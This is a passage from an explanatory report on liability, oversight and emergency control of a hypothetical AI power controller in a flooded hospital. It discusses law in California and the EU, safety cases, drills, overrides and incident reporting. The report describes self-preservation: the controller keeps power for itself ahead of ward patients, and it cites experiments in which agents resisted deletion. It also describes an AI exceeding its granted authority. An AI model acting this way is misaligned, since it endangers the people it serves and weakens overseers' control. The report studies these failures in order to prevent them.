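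| Family's case against the maker | The design caused the death. The maker must then show that its benefits outweighed its risks | The controller was defective and caused the death. The court may presume either |
| Maker's main arguments | The 10 kW protected intensive care, and the hospital was also at fault | The controller was as safe as people could expect, or nobody could have discovered the defect |
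| Family's case against the hospital | The hospital or its employees were careless | National negligence law, without the directive's presumptions |
| Hospital's main arguments | It reasonably trusted the maker, or has immunity in a declared emergency | It reasonably trusted the maker |

In California, the claim against the maker looks strong. The family can prove from the battery readings that the controller kept 10 kW and that the sockets failed after six hours. The family doesn't need to know why the controller behaved that way, and AB 316 stops the maker from blaming the controller. The maker's evidence about protecting intensive care is relevant, but the 3 kW mode undermines it.

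The family would have to prove more against the hospital. Careful managers would have run a practice flood. If the controller always kept its 10 kW, one practice flood would probably have shown it. If it did so only rarely, the hospital could make the same argument about missed faults as the maker in the negligence example. California caps compensation for grief and similar losses in medical negligence cases, at $650,000 for a death in 2026. That cap could apply here if a court treated the hospital's power supply as part of its medical care.

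The European family could ask the court to order disclosure of the training records. If the maker refused, the court would presume a defect. If it complied and the records showed simulated floods with no staff in them, the family would have good evidence of a defect. If the records were unintelligible, the family could instead show that a defect was likely. The maker could hardly argue that self-protection by AI agents was undiscoverable in January 2027, after so many published experiments.

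Using the controller doesn't make the hospital a manufacturer. The hospital could become one if it substantially changed the system outside the maker's control, for example by retraining it to favour intensive care, and then put it back into service. Otherwise, the European family's claim against the hospital may be harder to win than its claim against the maker.

The two systems also divide damages between the defendants differently. Say the family has lost $500,000 in income and a Californian jury awards another $1 million for the loss of a parent. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the maker and 40% on the hospital. Each defendant is liable for all of the lost income, but only for its own share of the $1 million. If the maker is bankrupt, the hospital pays $500,000 + $400,000 = $900,000, and the family doesn't receive the other $600,000. Under the European directive, the hospital's fault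 doesn't reduce what the maker owes the family. A solvent maker pays all the damages that national law allows, then tries to recover a share from the hospital. If the maker is bankrupt, the family has to rely on its weaker claim against the hospital.

### Can anyone be convicted?

Punishing the controller would achieve little. Its owner would pay any fine, and switching it off for good would be a repair or, at most, a precaution. Sparrow argues that punishment requires something that can suffer. Courts punish companies even though they can't suffer either, but a fine on a company reaches directors and shareholders who can change how it behaves. Threatening an AI agent with punishment could even backfire, since agents in the SurvAIval experiments resisted permanent deletion more than restriction.

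People can be convicted of causing a death if they were grossly careless, meaning much more careless than they would have to be to owe compensation. So far, prosecutors have mostly charged the person closest to the machine. A Tesla driver whose car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people near Los Angeles in 2019 pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and also received probation. Swiss courts, by contrast, convicted managers of the air traffic control company after the Überlingen collision.

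In the English case *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to look properly at images of a boy's eyes, which would have revealed a condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction for gross negligence manslaughter. A person is guilty of that offence only if the facts they knew at the time made a serious risk of death obvious, and facts that a proper examination would have revealed don't count. This rule is awkward for opaque systems, because a manager who never tested the controller might be safer from conviction than one who tested it, saw it keep its 10 kW and installed it anyway. The second manager is probably more culpable, but the rule gives managers a reason not to test. Safety laws that punish the failure to test, whether or not anyone dies, are a better way to deal with the first manager.

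Companies can sometimes be convicted even if no individual is. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. The fine was about $3.5 million, which is very little compared with the some $13.5 billion it had agreed to pay victims of its fires. In the United Kingdom, an organisation commits corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in the way it manages its activities causes a death, and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. In the first prosecution of a hospital trust under this law, over a patient who died in 2012, the judge directed an acquittal. A supplier whose controller reflects many small decisions by junior engineers might also escape conviction, because the failure has to involve senior managers.

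Criminal and civil cases over the same disaster can end very differently. When Hurricane Katrina flooded Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans in 2005, the backup power failed, and rescuers later recovered 45 bodies. Police arrested a doctor and two nurses on suspicion of killing patients with injections, but a grand jury refused to indict the doctor. Families sued over the hospital's preparation, including its emergency power and evacuation plans, and the hospital's owner settled the case for $25 million in 2011.

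### Public hospitals and immunity

Public bodies often have protection that private companies lack. The British corporate manslaughter law covers public hospitals, but it excludes their emergency decisions about the order in which to treat patients. It also excludes public authorities' policy decisions, such as how to divide a budget. A hospital still owes a duty as the occupier of its building, so prosecutors could argue that the exclusion for treatment order doesn't cover the power supply.

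In California a public hospital is liable only where a statute makes it so. The claim is most often based on an employee's negligence, and the family normally has to present it within six months. This route works badly when a controller caused the harm, because a controller is not an employee. If the family can't identify a person who was careless, it may have to show that the building itself was in a dangerous condition or that the hospital broke a legal duty.

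Californian law also protects private hospitals that provide services in a declared emergency at officials' request, unless they do harm wilfully. This is sensible, because a hospital that feared lawsuits might close during a flood. But the immunity should not cover what the managers did months earlier, when they installed the controller without testing it. AB 316 doesn't settle whether it does, because it leaves every other defence in place.

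### Insurance and compensation funds

Winning a claim doesn't compensate the victim if the defendant can't pay. Many countries therefore require drivers to carry insurance, and California requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 goes further for approved self-driving cars. The insurer must pay the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for hospital controllers would let the family collect before disputes about the training data were resolved.

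Insurers can also encourage precautions. If a hospital faces one claim of €4 million every 50 years, the insurer needs about €80,000 a year to cover it. If drills halve the likelihood of a claim, the insurer could charge up to €40,000 a year less, which may pay for the drills. But the insurer has to know how often such systems fail, and nobody has much experience with AI controllers in floods. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A law that made insurance compulsory would achieve little if no insurer offered it, or if one faulty update bankrupted them all.

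A fund can pay when no one is liable or the liable company has gone bankrupt. The European directive permits but doesn't require member states to use one in both situations, preferably without public money. Slovakia's new law doesn't set one up, according to Wolf Theiss. The United States has financed compensation for vaccine injuries since 1988 through a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless. New Zealand has covered nearly all accidental injuries through a similar no-fault scheme since 1974 and in return bars most lawsuits for compensation.

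A levy on each controller sold could finance a similar fund. It would suit the rare death that occurs even though everyone was careful and followed the law. But a fund that paid for every death would remove much of the maker's financial reason to build a 3 kW mode, and the family would be paid without seeing the training records. The fund should therefore pay the family promptly and take over the family's right to sue, so that the maker still has to disclose those records and, if the controller was defective, repay the fund.

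## How can emergency decisions be controlled and examined?

A lawsuit over the two ward patients could begin only after their deaths, and it might take years. The hospital, its supplier and the authorities can do much without a court, but they have to do most of it before the flood, because nobody can write a plan and train a team while the battery is running down.

### Writing down the controller's authority

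The hospital should start with a written grant of authority that states what the controller may do without asking, who approved this, and when the authority begins and ends. For example, the grant might let the controller cut off ward circuits by itself only if the mains has failed and the duty engineer has not answered two calls in ten minutes. This authority might lapse after two hours, or as soon as an engineer reached the panel. An expiry time keeps temporary authority from becoming permanent, but everyone may still be out of reach when the authority expires. The grant should therefore also state what takes over at that point, such as the fixed rule based on the battery level.

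People also need to rank what gets power, and it is better to rank equipment than rooms. Suppose the breathing machines on the wards need 4 kW, and an electrician has put their sockets on a separate circuit. Supplying intensive care, those sockets and the controller in its 3 kW mode for ten hours takes (60 + 4 + 3) × 10 = 670 kWh. The other 330 kWh runs the rest of the wards, at 46 kW, for about seven hours and ten minutes. If the breathing machines shared a circuit with the lights, no controller could cut one and keep the other on, so both would stop after seven hours and twenty-four minutes. The separate circuit keeps the breathing machines running for all ten hours, while the other ward patients lose power fourteen minutes sooner.

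### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. It usually starts from one main claim and breaks it into smaller ones that somebody can check. The hospital's main claim might be that patients are at least as safe with the controller as with the fixed rule. A smaller claim would be that the controller gives up its power when staff can manage without it, and the evidence would include simulated floods in which staff take part.

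The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires a safety case from any company that wants to put self-driving cars into public service. The company must show that the car is safe both when a part fails and when everything works as intended. The case must also cover the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company must justify leaving out any required element, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review the case.

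During the San Francisco power cut, many of Waymo's robotaxis sent requests for help to the same remote staff at once. A safety case about a single car would not have covered this problem. For the same reason, a hospital's safety case should cover the engineer, the telephones and the manual panel as well as the controller.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it already assumed the Nimrod was safe. A supplier that hopes to sell its controller will be tempted to assume that it is safe too, so the hospital should pay somebody else to look for flaws in the safety case.

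### Drills and the manual fallback

After a total blackout, grid operators begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, then gradually reconnect other stations and areas. Spain did this quickly in April 2025, but its competition regulator found that nobody had ever tested the whole process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Some of the power stations in the contingency plans were unavailable, so the operators had to use others.

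A hospital with only one manual panel has no backup if staff can't use it. Suppose switching by hand requires an engineer in the building (90% likely), a key to the panel room (95%), a working lamp (95%) and an up-to-date circuit plan (90%). If these are independent, all four are available only 73% of the time, and a flood makes each of them less likely. An unannounced drill at night would probably reveal a missing key, but a review of the written plan would not.

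In *Regulating Robotaxis*, law professors Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) want regulators to test robotaxi companies in a similar way. Simulations would show whether a company has enough vehicles and a workable emergency plan, and whether its cars would still function with water on the roads, police officers directing traffic by hand, and communications down. The professors would also let emergency officials temporarily direct robotaxis during an evacuation.

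They had already proposed the simulations in a version dated 14 October 2025, about two months before the San Francisco power cut (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). In the same article, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". The earlier proposal supports his remark, which might otherwise be put down to hindsight.

A test can mislead if it is too small. A trial with ten cars at dark traffic lights would probably have gone well, because remote staff could have answered ten requests. A hospital drill can mislead in the same way if it takes place on a quiet afternoon with the full engineering team present.

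Walker Smith and Wansley expect companies to prepare too little for rare disasters unless regulators require it, because a vehicle kept for one earns nothing the rest of the time. Hospitals have a similar problem because drills take staff away from patients and bring in no money, so a regulator or an insurer may have to require them.

### Dividing up the work

Somebody has to own all these documents and drills. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a scheme. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign. A hospital could assign them like this:

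| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might have it at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the organisation manages the risk | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risk itself | The head of engineering |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owner and tracking the risk | The patient safety officer |
| Risk assurance | Checking whether the arrangements work | An auditor who had no part in buying the controller |

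The code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor, for example, can't vouch for the controller's decisions without seeing its records.

The hospital would be adopting this scheme voluntarily. The safety part of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models. It does not cover AI systems built from those models. The code is voluntary even for the developers it covers, according to a statement by its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

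It also divides the work within one organisation, so it would not stop the supplier and the hospital from each leaving responsibility for the 10 kW to the other. Their contract should name one person responsible for that risk.

### Intervening in an emergency

Most of California's detailed rules for interrupting a self-driving car come from AB 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties began on 1 July 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal website, a company whose cars run without a driver must keep a telephone line for the emergency services and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link to a person at the company. That person must be able to stop the car, move it as a firefighter or police officer directs, or let them move it. If the car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them.

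Officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an emergency zone. The order must state how long it will last, and the company has two minutes to pass it on to its fleet. The statute sets no time limit for the cars to leave, so a company could meet the two-minute deadline while its car was still blocking the street. FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* incorrectly describes the two minutes as the time a car has to leave.

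In California, police can issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule. The company normally has 72 hours to pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), according to CalMatters' summary of the law, *AB 1777* (2024). FOX LA says the law sets no specific penalty for repeated notices. But the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it can restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, and that a company can lose its permit if its cars are in a forbidden zone. For a business that depends on its permit, the risk of losing it is probably a stronger threat than a fine.

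The telephone line and the emergency zones need working communications, while an officer who knows how to use the override needs only to reach the car. After a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance. LegalReader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that police with the right training moved the car without much delay. A supplier's helpline also needs working communications, so the hospital should not rely on one when it could have a labelled switch that the night staff and the fire brigade know how to use.

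### Can human supervisors keep up?

Emergency control of Waymo's robotaxis failed during a December power outage in San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026 cited Waymo's own data, which showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The cars' requests for help also slowed Waymo's replies to the emergency services, and one reply took almost an hour, according to SFCTA. AB 1777 now requires a reply within 30 seconds.

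A queue of this kind can grow suddenly. Waymo has not disclosed its staffing, so this example assumes a team of 20 people who each need 30 seconds per request. Together they answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises that to 100, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 1,800 after half an hour. The next car then waits 45 minutes. A team twice as large would cut that wait to seven and a half minutes, which is still far too long if an ambulance is stuck behind the car.

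Waymo has partly dealt with the overload on human supervisors by reducing the number of requests its cars send them. One of its directors told the hearing that the company can now alert its cars to a regional power cut, so they don't have to request help at dark traffic lights. The change is reasonable, given how many dark intersections the cars had already crossed. But it removes a human check in unusual conditions, and the company's safety case should have to show that the cars can operate safely without that check.

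The San Francisco figures measure delay. They don't show how often a supervisor who looks at a wrong decision notices the error, and that rate probably differs greatly between a car and a power panel. The hospital can measure the rate in drills by having the controller give some wrong commands among the right ones. It should count both the mistakes the engineer catches and the correct decisions the engineer reverses.

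Both numbers matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose an engineer with twenty seconds per decision catches 55% of the wrong ones and reverses 3% of the right ones. The table compares 100 decisions by a controller that works well with 100 by one that has developed a fault.

| | Working well | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the controller | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions the engineer corrects | 1.1 | 22 |
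| Right decisions the engineer reverses | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 3.8 | 19.8 |

Hurried review of every decision nearly doubles the errors if the controller is good, but halves them if it is faulty. Some errors may be more serious than others, so a real hospital would have to consider their severity as well as their number.

This is an argument against making a hurried engineer approve every step, but it doesn't weaken the case for an override. The engineer needs a reason to suspect a fault, which a separate meter could provide. If the controller is still drawing 10 kW when the plan allows it 3 kW, the meter can trigger an alarm without anyone reviewing a hundred decisions.

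### Records and incident reports

The fault records missing from the Iberian blackout investigation were from Spain. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that grid operators in Portugal and France supplied their data on time, but that data from other companies in Spain was harder to collect. The plants' owners may well have had no logs to give, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a log never existed or someone would prefer not to share it.

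A record also has to cover the right period. California requires self-driving cars to carry a recorder that stores sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision. A robotaxi can block an ambulance without hitting anything, so this recorder would not have to capture the event. The state's new rules partly address this by requiring companies to report when their cars get stuck. A useful record for the hospital would cover ten hours and show the controller's power use and commands, as well as the engineer's orders. It should be copied to another building throughout the night, because the original may be flooded, and someone besides the supplier should be able to read it.

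The EU's AI Act also requires an AI system's provider, here the controller's maker, to report serious incidents. These include malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death (DLA Piper, 2025). A patient's death would seem to qualify if it happened because the controller had used up the wards' power. Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a link to its system, and at most ten days after learning of the incident. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and fifteen for most other incidents. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

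The maker must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule is particularly useful for a controller that learns, because a maker who retrained it, even with good intentions, could erase the priority that led to the patients' deaths.

The duty has several limits:

- It covers only high-risk systems. The controller may not be one, and the postponed rules for such systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.
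- Makers of medical devices, and companies under equivalent reporting rules, have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act. They report deaths through their own sector's system.
- The report goes to the authorities. Nothing in Article 73 entitles the families to a copy.

If the controller runs on one of the most advanced general-purpose models, that model's developer may have to report too. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a ten-day limit for reporting deaths, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

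### The Iberian panel and the San Francisco hearing

The official investigation of the Iberian blackout looked for causes and left others to assign blame. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes a panel of 49 members from grid operators, regulators and regional coordination centres. Its leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel published the facts in October 2025 and its analysis of the causes in March 2026, with 22 recommendations. One was to keep telecommunications working for at least 24 hours in a widespread power cut, a measure that could also help the flooded hospital.

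ENTSO-E's chairman called the final report "an expert analysis, not an attribution of liability". WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* quotes a similar notice from the earlier report, but that notice added that national authorities remained free to investigate and punish. Three of the panel's members came from Spain's regulator, the CNMC, which later brought cases against power companies. A plant owner's lawyer would have noticed this overlap and might have advised against volunteering much information, though the overlap doesn't show that anyone misused evidence.

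The San Francisco hearing came much closer to holding the company publicly to account. Elected politicians questioned Waymo managers in front of a full chamber, and the fire department and other agencies gave evidence. Waymo apologised, and one of its managers told the supervisors that the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps". That admission leaves out the decision to run a large fleet that depended on a small number of remote staff. The company would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would have more capacity.

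The ratio is the most important number for preventing a repeat, because it determines how fast the queue grows. Waymo could have given it to the regulator in confidence, even though it may have had commercial reasons to keep it from competitors. A city can hardly plan for the next power cut unless someone in authority knows the ratio.

The panel lacked some records even though it had promised not to blame anyone, and demands for answers at the hearing produced an apology but not the key figure. Candour and public pressure cannot replace a legal duty to keep records and hand them over.

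Spain is looking for fault separately, through its regulator, the CNMC. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and will leave the grid operator's until last. Only three cases concern very serious breaches. By early December 2026 the regulator had worked out the first penalties, for minor breaches, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). But it has stressed that these proceedings do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies, according to Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout*. A bereaved family could therefore read the panel's report and every penalty decision without learning whose breach, if anyone's, led to the death.

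### Candour or blame?

The best argument for inquiries without blame comes from aviation. People who expect punishment tend to stay silent, and then the next crew makes the same mistake. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. American law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. England has applied the idea to hospitals since 2023 through its Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which does not assign blame and generally may not disclose what staff tell it without a High Court order.

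The families can answer that they are owed more than a list of recommendations. A death caused by carelessness is a wrong as well as a technical failure, and an inquiry that avoids the word "fault" may seem to protect whoever was careless. European human rights law gives the families some support. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip, the European Court of Human Rights held that the state must be able to establish the causes of such deaths and identify the officials responsible.

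The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because machine records depend much less on candour than people's accounts do. A nurse may keep quiet out of fear, but the threat of a lawsuit does not change a log of the controller's power use. An inquiry can therefore protect the nurse's interview and still give the log to the families, their lawyers and the regulator. A company that knows this may record less, so the law has to require the log and penalise its absence.

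Investigators cannot answer every question from logs. Only the people who built the simulation know why its floods had no staff in them, and they may talk more freely to investigators who cannot punish them. That is a good reason to protect their interviews too, even if it makes a family's lawsuit harder.

An inquiry can be specific without assigning blame, as the German report on the Überlingen collision was in explaining the managers' part in it. The families got that explanation before the Swiss court's convictions, which seems better than the reverse order, although they had to wait years for the convictions.

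If the hospital's controller wrongly kept itself running, the main frameworks could help as follows.

| Framework | What it could prevent | What it could establish afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Written grant and ranked equipment | The controller taking power ahead of breathing machines, if a separate device enforces the limits | Whether the controller exceeded its authority |
| Safety case | The purchase of a controller that nobody had tested with staff present | What the supplier claimed, and on what evidence |
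| Drills and a manual panel | Dependence on the controller | Whether staff could have managed without it |
| The code of practice's four roles | Confusion within one organisation about who manages the risk | Who had the job of managing and checking it |
| Override and emergency line, as in AB 1777 | Further loss of power once somebody notices the problem | When staff tried to intervene, and how fast the supplier answered |
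| Incident report under the AI Act | The same failure at other hospitals | A suspected link between the controller and the deaths |
| Inquiry without blame | The same failure elsewhere, if hospitals follow its recommendations | The chain of causes, without a finding of fault |
| Public hearing | Little directly, though publicity may speed up repairs | What the company admits and what it refuses to disclose |
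| Regulator's proceedings | Later breaches, if the penalties are large enough | Whether a company broke a rule, though perhaps not whether the breach caused the deaths |
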